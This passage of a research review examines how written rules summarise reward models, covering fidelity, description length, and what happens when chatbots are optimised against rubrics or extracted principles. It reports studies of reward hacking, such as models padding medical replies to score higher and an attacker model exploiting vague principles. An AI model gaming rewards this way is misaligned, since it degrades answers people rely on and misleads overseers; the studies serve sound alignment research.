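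Some of these measures describe the whole rule set, and others describe the work of making one decision. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that a tree's depth limits the number of conditions behind any single decision. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, but deciding one case means checking at most ten conditions. Finding out whether the tree ever penalises honesty may require reading all the leaves.

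The size of a tree also doesn't translate directly into the size of a rule set. According to *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a tree of depth $L$ can always be rewritten as a set of at most $2^{L-1}$ rules with $L$ conditions each, but a rule set within those limits can't always be rewritten as a tree of depth $L$. In the paper's example, two rules with three conditions each need a tree of depth four. If two such rules had no conditions in common, the tree would need depth six, because in the worst case it has to check all six conditions.

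### What slows and misleads readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of size matter to readers in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For each case, they asked participants to predict the output, check a suggested output, or work out whether changing one input would make a difference. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

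| One more... | Seconds added, medicines | Seconds added, food |
|---|---|---|
| Newly introduced concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Term in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both topics, rules and terms for only one, and repetition for neither. Readers took about 24 seconds longer with five concepts than with one, and eight or nine seconds longer with ten rules than with two.

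Lage and colleagues found that readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined once than when its definition was written out inside the rules. They had expected the opposite. Shortening rules by inventing terms can therefore make a rule set harder to use. Written principles contain many such terms, like "professional language", usually without defining them.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew to put accuracy before speed, and practice questions had screened out careless participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who skim. Lage and colleagues also review earlier research in which very detailed explanations from medical decision software increased doctors' trust but led them to rely on the software too much.

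In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured how well people can use an explanation to predict a model's output. They showed 340 participants a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of both, each describing a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. Results did not differ significantly between trees of depth two and three, or between sets of three and six weights, though this is a narrow range of sizes.

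Having the tree on the screen mattered more. With the tree in view, participants predicted the network's output correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine. Without it, they were right 64% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. On wine, they scored 72% from memory, compared with 64% for those who had learned the tree.

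The researchers had chosen cases on which the explanations matched the network 90% of the time. Anyone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, but participants using it scored 11 to 15 points lower. The rules' fidelity therefore overstated how well a person using them could predict the network. Participants did even worse when asked to flip the network's output by changing one input. On wine, they managed this 27% of the time with the tree and 44% with the weights. The public may do worse than these participants, because 300 other recruits failed a comprehension check and didn't take part.

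Asking people which form they prefer is a poor substitute for such tests. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four forms of a rule for loan and fraud decisions. With every form, 92% to 100% of responses correctly identified how a feature affected the prediction. But finance professionals most often preferred "directional" rules (57% of assessments), while AI researchers preferred rules that award points (72%).

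### Fidelity against size

A researcher can plot fidelity against the number of rules and look for the point where further rules add little. With *NN2Rules*, the curve is known to end at perfect fidelity, because the full rule lists match their networks exactly. The method works through a network layer by layer and records which combinations of input values make each unit active. Its rules predict "yes", and any case they don't cover counts as "no".

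The researchers extracted full rule lists from four networks, each with hidden layers of six and three units. They then removed every rule that applied to no training cases.

| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, cut list | Cut list's fidelity | Cut list's fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
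| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Dropping 96% of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one point on the income data, but dropping 10% lowered it by more than five points on the car data. The car data contain every possible combination of features exactly once, so no test case appears in training, and cutting removes any rule that covers only test cases.

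The last column shows that the cut lists disagreed with the nursery and car networks on nearly half of the networks' errors. There are only two classes, so the list gave the right answer each time. This is useful if the list is going to replace the network, but someone debugging the network could read all 242 nursery rules without finding the cause of nearly half its errors. The car figure is very uncertain, since the percentages reported for that dataset suggest that the network made only 13 errors in the test.

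An empty rule list already has some fidelity because it predicts "no" for every case, and the network often predicts "no" too. The rules that cover the most training cases add most of the further gain, so the curve of fidelity against list size rises steeply and then flattens.

The number of rules at the end of the curve depends partly on the method. The full income list has about seven times as many rules as the training data has distinct "yes" cases (1,793), though it also covers combinations that never occurred in that data. *NN2Rules* considers features in a fixed order, which splits what could be one rule into several, so a different algorithm might describe the same network exactly with fewer rules.

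Adding more written principles can also reduce accuracy. When Clifford and colleagues combined their refined principles by majority vote, accuracy improved little after the first 20 to 30. On the Chatbot Arena data, it fell beyond that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

### The same rule as a tally and as a tree

Suppose 29 principles each vote for reply A or reply B, and the reply with more votes wins. The instruction for combining the votes takes one sentence, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree that always picks the same winner must be enormous.

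Let $d$ be the number of principles, and let it be odd so that there are no ties. Any leaf where the tree picks A must come after at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A. With fewer, all the unchecked votes could go to B, and the tree would be wrong. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes are left unchecked, so the leaf covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ of the possible voting patterns. A wins in half of the $2^d$ patterns, so the tree needs at least $2^{d-1}/2^{(d-1)/2} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves that pick A.

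With 29 principles, this is $2^{14}$, or 16,384 leaves. The leaves that pick B double the total to at least 32,768. The exact minimum is $\binom{30}{15}$, or about 155 million, because the tree can stop only when one reply reaches 15 votes, and that is how many sequences of votes end that way.

A priority vote over the same principles needs only $2d+1$ leaves, or 59. The tree checks the most accurate principle first, picks a reply if that principle applies, and otherwise moves on to the next.

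These counts are for exact copies, and a small tree can come close to a majority vote on real data. Even so, the trees that Clifford and colleagues fitted to votes on their refined principles agreed more often with the priority vote (95.5% of test pairs) than with the majority vote (83.7%).

A size limit favours some kinds of values over others, depending on the form of the rules. If a person gives many considerations equal weight, their values are simple to write as a tally but very complicated to write as a decision tree. Researchers should therefore try more than one form of rule before concluding that a reward model is too complex to summarise.

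### Paying for rules in bits

Description length measures the rules and their errors in the same unit. Imagine sending a colleague the labels for a set of preference pairs whose replies the colleague already has. Without any rules, each label takes one bit, for A or B. With rules, the message contains the rules followed by whatever is needed to correct their mistakes:

$$L = L(\text{rules}) + L(\text{labels} \mid \text{rules}).$$

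The best rule set is the one that makes the whole message shortest. An extra rule belongs in the set only if it shortens the corrections by more than its own length.

If the rules match a share $p$ of the labels and their errors follow no pattern, an efficient code needs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per label. At 65% agreement, $H$ is 0.934, so the rules save about 0.066 bits per pair. Suppose the rules are 150 words long and each word costs 10 bits. The rules then cost 1,500 bits and pay for themselves only after about 23,000 pairs.

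| Agreement | Bits saved per pair | Pairs needed to repay 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.066 | 23,000 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 7,900 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 2,800 |

Clifford and colleagues had at most 800 training pairs per dataset. Sending 800 labels without rules takes 800 bits, so 150 words of rules couldn't have saved more bits than they took to send, even if they agreed with every label. Rules that describe a reward model are more likely to save bits overall, because the model can label as many pairs as a researcher likes and its labels contain no human noise.

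The same arithmetic shows when to stop adding principles. A ten-word principle takes 100 bits to state. If it raises agreement from 65% to 66%, it saves about 0.009 bits per pair, so it needs roughly 11,000 pairs to save as many bits as it uses.

The figure of 10 bits per word is an assumption, and halving it would halve the number of pairs needed. Rules that also indicate which of their verdicts are nearly certain would save more than the formula suggests.

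A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the knowledge a language model uses to apply the rules. "Prefer practical steps" can be three words long only because the reader already understands what practical steps are. That knowledge adds nothing to the message length if sender and receiver have the same language model, but then the baseline should be the model's predictions without the rules. If the model matches 60% of the labels by itself and 65% with the rules, the rules save only 0.037 bits per pair, and it takes about 41,000 pairs to offset the length of 150 words of rules. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with people less often with the extracted rules than without them, so no number of pairs would offset the rules' length there.

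A different executor would make different errors and need different corrections, so a description length for written principles is meaningful only for a particular executor.

### Could the rules have fitted anything?

A family of rules can fit well just because it's flexible. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting a theory to data that nobody produced. They generate random patterns that meet a few basic assumptions, fit the theory to each one, and compare its error with that of a naive guess. The average is the theory's restrictiveness:

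$$r = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{d(\mathcal{F}, f)}{d(f_{\text{naive}}, f)}\right].$$

Here $f$ is a random pattern, $d(\mathcal{F}, f)$ is the error of the version of the theory that fits $f$ best, and $d(f_{\text{naive}}, f)$ is the error of the naive guess. Restrictiveness is 0 if the theory can fit every pattern perfectly and 1 if it never beats the naive guess.

They applied this to cumulative prospect theory, the nearly complete theory of how people value lotteries. In the random patterns, each lottery's value had to lie between its two prizes, and better lotteries had to have higher values. A version of the theory with three adjustable numbers was again 95% complete on real answers, but it averaged 71% on the random patterns, so much of its success could come from its flexibility.

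| Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two, both for how people distort probabilities | 91% | 0.49 |
| Two, one for probabilities and one for the value of money | 84% | 0.43 |
| One, for the value of money | 18% | 0.81 |

The two versions with two adjustable parameters are the same size by the usual count, but one fits real answers better and random answers worse than the other. Fudenberg and colleagues reasonably consider that version the better theory.

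This check is still needed when fidelity is measured on held-out cases. With enough data, a very flexible family of rules can do well on new cases whatever the pattern is. High held-out fidelity then shows that the family can copy the model, but not that the model has the structure the rules describe.

For extracted principles, a researcher could assign labels to the pairs at random, repeat the extraction, and score the new principles on those same pairs. If they matched 65% of the random labels, matching 70% of the real training labels would be unimpressive. Writing principles in ordinary language restricts them very little. The original method for extracting constitutions did almost as well on the reversed AlpacaEval labels as on the real ones. Any restriction must therefore come mainly from limits on the number and length of the principles.

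Completeness and restrictiveness often favour different theories, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave the choice between them to the researcher. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility into one description length. The message again has a part that gets shorter as the fit improves, but the charge for the theory now depends on its flexibility instead of its wording:

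$$\text{COMP} = \log \sum_{u} P_{\hat\theta(u)}(u).$$

For every dataset $u$ that could have occurred, the sum adds the probability given to $u$ by the version of the theory that fits it best. With $n$ preference pairs, there are $2^n$ possible sets of labels. A single fixed rule with a fixed error rate assigns them probabilities that add up to 1, so the charge is zero. A family that could fit every set of labels perfectly has a sum of $2^n$ and a charge of $n$ bits, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without any theory.

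Cueva compared two theories of risky choice that each have two adjustable parameters. In expected utility theory, both parameters affect how quickly extra money loses its value, so their effects overlap. In dual theory, one parameter controls how sharply people distort probabilities and the other controls how optimistic the distortion is. The complexity penalty, calculated with natural logarithms, was 1.88 for expected utility theory and 5.12 for dual theory.

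Cueva then simulated 10,000 datasets in which expected utility was the true theory. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that count adjustable parameters, picked it only 48% of the time, compared with 68% for cross-validation and 99% for description length. When dual theory was true, all four methods were right about 99% of the time, so the methods that ignored flexibility erred in favour of the more flexible theory.

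The sum is impractical to compute for written principles because it requires finding the best possible list of principles for every set of labels. Counting words is much easier but is a weak measure of flexibility. Repeating the extraction on random labels is probably the best available compromise.

### Readable features and predictive features

Even when rule sets are the same size, a method can make them more readable but less predictive. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared five methods that each describe a language model's preferences with 32 features. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between replies in 27,734 pairs, and measured how well the features predicted those choices.

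All five methods start from embeddings. Three use only the difference between the two replies' embeddings. One of these uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the replies vary most. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did for human choices. The third trains a larger autoencoder and keeps the 32 features that best predict the choices. The two "supervised" methods first train a neural network to predict the choices, then extract features from inside it.

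To test whether a feature was readable, the researchers had one language model describe it from five examples and another apply the description to 100 new pairs in which the feature was strong. A feature passed if the second model's results matched the feature's actual values significantly better than chance.

| Method | Readable features out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
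| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 features selected | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

For GPT-5.1, the sparse autoencoder achieved about a third of the supervised methods' gain over guessing but gave at least three times as many readable features. It also gave more than four times as many readable features as ordinary PCA and predicted almost as well, so PCA seems a poor choice here.

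Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the supervised methods' advantage to a nonlinear relation between the embeddings and the choices. Some of the advantage may simply come from the inputs. The supervised networks received the prompt as well as the replies, while the other methods received only the difference between the replies. With the prompt, the networks could learn that a short answer suits some questions and not others.

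As with Movva and colleagues' features, the predictions use numerical values instead of descriptions, so the table probably overstates how well all five methods work as sources of written rules. The predictions also use the unreadable features, while a reader of the sparse autoencoder's results would have only 18 descriptions. The relevant score for a rule set would be how well those 18 descriptions alone predict the choices.

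## What happens when a system is optimised against the rules

Fidelity and accuracy measure how well the rules describe judgments on existing replies. Developers can also use the rules as a target, by training a chatbot to write replies that score highly or by generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest score. In a fidelity test, a reply that the rules overrate is one error among thousands, but optimisation makes such replies more common because it favours the highest scores.

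### Picking the best of many replies

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies get the top score from the rules even though the reward model would reject them. A developer draws $N$ replies to a prompt and keeps the one that the rules score highest, a method called best-of-N. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being overrated, the chance that at least one is overrated is $1 - 0.98^N$, or 87% for 100 replies.

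Suppose the rules match the reward model's scores exactly on the other 98% of replies, and those scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The rules score the overrated replies 1, and the model scores them 0. The rules' fidelity on random pairs of replies is then 96%.

| Replies drawn | Chance that at least one is overrated | Model's average score for the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.44 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.68 |
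| 20 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.12 |

Picking from seven replies works better than taking the first one, but picking from 100 works much worse.

The 87% figure assumes that overrated replies occur independently and at the same rate on every prompt. If they all come from a tenth of the prompts, where they make up 20% of replies, a pool of 100 replies will include at least one on nearly all of those prompts and none on the others, so the overall chance falls to 10%. Any unevenness between prompts lowers the figure.

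Ties also make overrated picks less common. If the rules give top marks to another 18% of replies, which deserve them, and the developer breaks ties at random, only about 10% of picks from sets of 100 replies are overrated. This is still five times the share of overrated replies among all replies.

### Regret, and when a small error guarantees little of it

Regret is the average quality a better way of choosing replies would have achieved, minus the average quality actually achieved. In the example, choosing from 100 replies by the reward model's own scores would average 0.89, so choosing by the rules has a regret of 0.77. A researcher can compute this regret from the model's scores, but measuring regret by human standards requires people to rate the chosen replies afresh.

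Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how regret depends on average error. They studied an imperfect reward model as the scorer and true quality as the standard, but the mathematics is the same with rules as the scorer. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error on replies that the chatbot ordinarily writes. For large enough $N$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

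$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible score, and $C$, the coverage, measures how much more often the better way of choosing produces its replies than the chatbot does alone. The first term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply. The second term rises because best-of-N can make a reply up to $N$ times as common as it was, and the scorer may be badly wrong about those replies.

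In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.02, so the second term is 0.37 for seven replies and 1.41 for 100. At 100 replies, the term exceeds the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any small average error, there are cases with good coverage in which regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The growth is therefore not just the result of a loose bound, and a small average error doesn't guarantee small regret unless something limits the optimisation.

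Some stronger conditions do give a guarantee:

- **A limit on the number of replies.** Suppose the better way of choosing never makes any reply more than $C_\infty$ times as common. Huang and colleagues show that with $N$ a little above $C_\infty$, regret is at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$, again apart from logarithmic factors.
- **A limit on the largest error.** If the rules are never wrong by more than $\delta$ on any reply, their pick is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best reply in the sample, whatever its size. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise gives a regret bound that depends on the largest error. A test on random replies can't establish the largest error.
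- **A limit on how much more common a reply can become.** Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose picking at random from the top $1/M$ of replies. No reply can then become more than about $M$ times as common.

With $M = 10$, overrated replies would make up 20% of picks in the example, and the average score would be about 0.69. That is slightly better than the best result in the table, and drawing more replies wouldn't lower it.

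Sriraman and Block measure the scorer's error on random pairs of replies, a measure similar to fidelity. Their guarantee covers the win rate, which is how often the chosen reply beats an ordinary one. They also prove that a small pairwise error can't guarantee small regret in average quality. The win rate counts a slightly worse reply and a reply that gets someone killed as one loss each, so a good win rate gives little reassurance where rare replies can do great harm.

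Scoring errors matter most near the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that maximises a chatbot's score while penalising departures from the original chatbot. It assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the scorer may misrank replies but its scores have the same spread. A mistake about replies scored $u$ then has a weight proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.2$, a mistake at the top of the scale counts 148 times as much as an equal mistake at the bottom.

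A language model then wrote a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria for judging replies. On pairs of weak replies, the rubrics picked the same reply as a judge model 66.2% of the time. On pairs of stronger replies, they did so only 40.3% of the time, partly because ties counted as errors. A rule set's overall fidelity may be a poor predictor of how well it ranks the replies that optimisation produces.

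### Rules that leave something out

The rules may also omit something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this case with four main assumptions:

1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
2. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them.
3. The objective rewards some of the attributes and doesn't mention the rest.
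4. The system keeps optimising until it has raised the objective as far as possible.

If the system settles on a final state, every attribute the rules don't mention ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources for an attribute the rules do mention and raise the objective, so the optimisation would not have finished.

Their main theorem assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or pushes welfare below any chosen level. Under that assumption, if an attribute the designer left out can fall low enough, optimisation eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. This holds whichever attributes are left out.

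Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, so early results would make the objective look good. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to 14.1.

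The same example shows why a missing rule can do more harm than an inaccurate one. If the objective includes all four attributes but gives well-being half its proper weight, the state that maximises the objective has a total of 19.4 and well-being of 2.8. If the objective omits well-being, the total is 17.3 and well-being is zero. Even an underweighted rule penalises the system for reducing well-being, but without the rule there is no penalty. However, giving revenue three times its proper weight also lowers the total to 17.3, and a rule that rewarded the opposite of what people want could be worse than no rule.

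The second assumption is strong. A chatbot can probably become more polite without becoming less accurate, so a rule set that omitted politeness might do little damage. But completeness does compete with brevity, and caution with directness. The model also assumes that optimisation continues to its limit, whereas real training usually stops earlier.

### Chatbots trained on explicit rules

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 trained chatbots on rubrics. The chatbot writes several replies, a judge model scores each one against the rubric's criteria, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

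In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models more capable than the judges then checked the results. Among medical criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

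A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. After medical training with that judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% of prompts when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

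The rubrics' contents fit this result. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the link as a correlation because they didn't retrain with different criteria. They also ran each configuration only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine and tests a different explanation, that adding up scores across criteria lets easy ones make up for failing a crucial one. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, then used a judge model that wasn't involved in the training to score its replies in two ways. For this experiment only, coverage means the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether a reply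 clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

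Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's replies were about four times as long as the original's. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's medical replies, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%.

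Before any training, the researchers could see an incentive to game the reward. Adding the name of a relevant item to a reply, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A reply that dropped its key recommendation and added a name could therefore score higher than the original.

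Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the method of combining rules clearly matters. Most of the loss remained, so the rubrics may also omit something. The finding is also relevant to extracted principles, because a majority vote adds them up too.

Rubric training doesn't always make replies worse. In the same study, both judges that used no rubric preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing in nearly every pair. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that gains from training on expert-guided rubrics also appeared when two judges evaluated without a rubric.

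In *RAR^2* (2026), human experts blindly compared replies from two models, one trained on ordinary rubrics and the other on rubrics designed to give more reliable scores. They preferred the second model's reply on 72 of 100 health questions and the first model's on 9. On 100 professional questions, the counts were 79 and 18. Better rubrics evidently help, but the experts didn't compare either model with the untrained one, so training could have made both worse.

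### Extracted principles under pressure

Most of these experiments used rubrics written for individual prompts, so there is less evidence about training on general principles extracted from preference data. *Beyond Preferences* trained a model on each of two extracted constitutions, but the researchers read the replies to 100 hostile prompts themselves instead of using an independent score. Henneking and Beger put extracted constitutions into a model's instructions without training on them, and found no clear improvement on AlpacaEval.

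Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested extracted principles more directly in *PReMISE*, using an attacker model to write replies that should score highly on a principle while violating its purpose. For instance, a judge applying a vague rule to be "helpful, factual, and clear" might reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. A second model, which didn't see the scores, checked whether each high-scoring reply really violated the principle's purpose.

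Attempts to exploit the principles that Roy and colleagues extracted succeeded 46.4% of the time. They then revised the wording, for example by adding limits on the score or saying what not to reward, and the rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can therefore agree about a principle that is easy to exploit. The attacks were deliberate, so ordinary training might find fewer exploits or take longer to find them.

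### Limiting the optimisation and updating the rules

Developers could stop training before the damage outweighs the gain, but it is difficult to know when. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training score kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. They propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The chatbot writes replies with the rubric in its instructions, and the researcher measures how much less probability the chatbot assigns to those replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the chatbot learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

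*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead tracks the training judge's scores alongside those of a stronger judge. A constant difference may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing difference suggests that the chatbot is learning to exploit the training judge. To reduce this exploitation, it proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training.

Penalising departures from the original chatbot also limits optimisation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty restored appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning, so the chatbot's scores on both measures were nearly the same as the original's.

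Updating the rules is more promising in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly revise the objective to include whatever they currently care about most, relative to the resources it takes. In the recommendation example, that means optimising revenue and engagement at first, then stopping or switching once diversity and well-being have fallen to 5. The guarantee holds only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. People must also notice what is running short, which is hard if nobody has thought to measure it.

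Zhang and colleagues updated the rubrics by having a language model compare two very good replies and add criteria that distinguished them. Repeating this with varied replies raised the trained chatbot's win rate on medical questions against a stronger version of the same model from 21.7% to 34.4%. The model that had written the rubrics also judged the win rate, but scores on a separate medical benchmark, with criteria from physicians, rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. The revised rubrics delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

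### The learned model has the same weakness

Developers who optimise against the reward model instead can run into the same failure. Huang and colleagues' theorems are about learned reward models, and their experiments showed the failure in practice. They used a reward model to choose among a chatbot's answers to school mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, accuracy first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising. A selection method that limits the influence of high scores avoided the decline.

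The rules may be a safer or riskier target than the reward model, depending on which replies each one overrates. The reward model may have learned to penalise rambling or false claims that no rule mentions, so replacing it with the rules would remove a useful restraint. It may also reward flattery that the rules don't reward. High fidelity on ordinary replies doesn't show which target is safer, because the rules and the model can agree on nearly all of those replies and still give their highest scores to different bad ones.

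For a direct comparison, researchers could optimise one copy of a chatbot against the rules and another against the reward model, by similar amounts, then have people judge both sets of replies without seeing either score. If both copies gave poor replies, the written rules would be easier to repair, because correcting a reward model usually takes new preference pairs and more training.

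## What agreement would make the rules an adequate specification of values

Researchers have not agreed on whether matching a reward model on, for example, 95% of new pairs is enough to make a rule set the standard for what a chatbot should do. Few have proposed a cut-off, and their standards differ.

### Proposed thresholds

Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, sets no threshold for agreement. He says it's unclear how high $R^2$ must be to show that a simple model is close enough to the original, and asks whether it should be 50%, 80% or 99%. He adds that a simple model can be very close to the original on one part of the data and far off on another.

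Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives 90% agreement as an example of too little, because if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust them or the model they explain. Rudin names no higher figure that would be enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the objection without a number, saying only that people can't trust an explanation that differs from the model "often enough". Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, and a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary anyway.

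This argument is partly overstated. A wrong explanation undermines trust in the model only if the explanation was the reason for trusting it, and a poor summary of a good reward model doesn't make the reward model worse. People can also trust some rules and not others, as in Johansson and colleagues' tree, where each leaf is scored separately. But the argument is much stronger when nobody knows which tenth is wrong.

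Some researchers do commit to numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that describe neural networks trained to make predictions from tables of data. A rule counts as faithful if it meets four conditions:

- Its outputs have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's, averaged over 49 datasets.
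- Its kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, is at least 0.8.
- It still matches the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

On preference pairs in random order, a kappa of 0.8 means 90% agreement, the figure Rudin considers too low. The two positions are compatible because Rudin is writing about decisions such as bail and parole, while the study of tabular models investigates how a network works. The study also varied the first two cut-offs and found that its main conclusion held, which is a better defence than any argument for 0.85 in particular.

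### Four uses, four levels

*Surrogate Fidelity* recommends validating a stand-in model at the level of analysis one intends to perform. The same advice suits extracted rules.

A summary of a dataset can be useful even if it predicts choices poorly. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset to recover about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Of the 47 features that significantly predicted choices, three outside researchers rated 41 as helpful. Some annotators had also explained in writing why they preferred a reply, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of replies, compared with 33% for inactive features.

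An auditor looking for flaws may need only one true rule. If a reward model gives higher scores to flattery, a developer can act on that without knowing the rest of its values. *Annexe 3* of the guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends simple stand-in models for diagnosing problems and exposing bias, but warns that they often miss interactions between features.

High agreement can also mislead an auditor. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that this didn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could match COMPAS closely even if COMPAS used only the other two. Rules used for an audit therefore have to rely on the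 same factors as the model, as well as match its outputs.

Rules for ranking replies need to get the order right when one reply is clearly better. Swapping two nearly equal replies does little harm. If a developer uses the ranking to pick the best of many replies, mistakes about the highest-scoring ones matter most, because they determine how much worse the chosen reply is than the best one available (the regret).

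Replacing the model is the most demanding use of the rules, but it doesn't require the most fidelity. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. If accuracy is the only concern, the rules can replace COMPAS no matter how often their predictions for individual defendants differ from its predictions. But Rudin's claim that simple models often lose no accuracy mainly concerns records with a few meaningful columns, and chatbot replies are much harder to reduce to that form.

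### Weighing disagreements by their cost

A percentage of agreement treats every disagreement as equally bad. To weigh them by their consequences, divide the cases into kinds. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of cases of kind $k$, $d_k$ the rate of disagreement among them, and $c_k$ the average cost of one disagreement. The expected harm per case is

$$H = \sum_k \pi_k\, d_k\, c_k.$$

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 preference pairs are serious, for instance because one reply would help someone hurt themselves. A disagreement costs 100 units on a serious pair and 1 unit on an ordinary pair. Two rule sets, X and Y, give these results:

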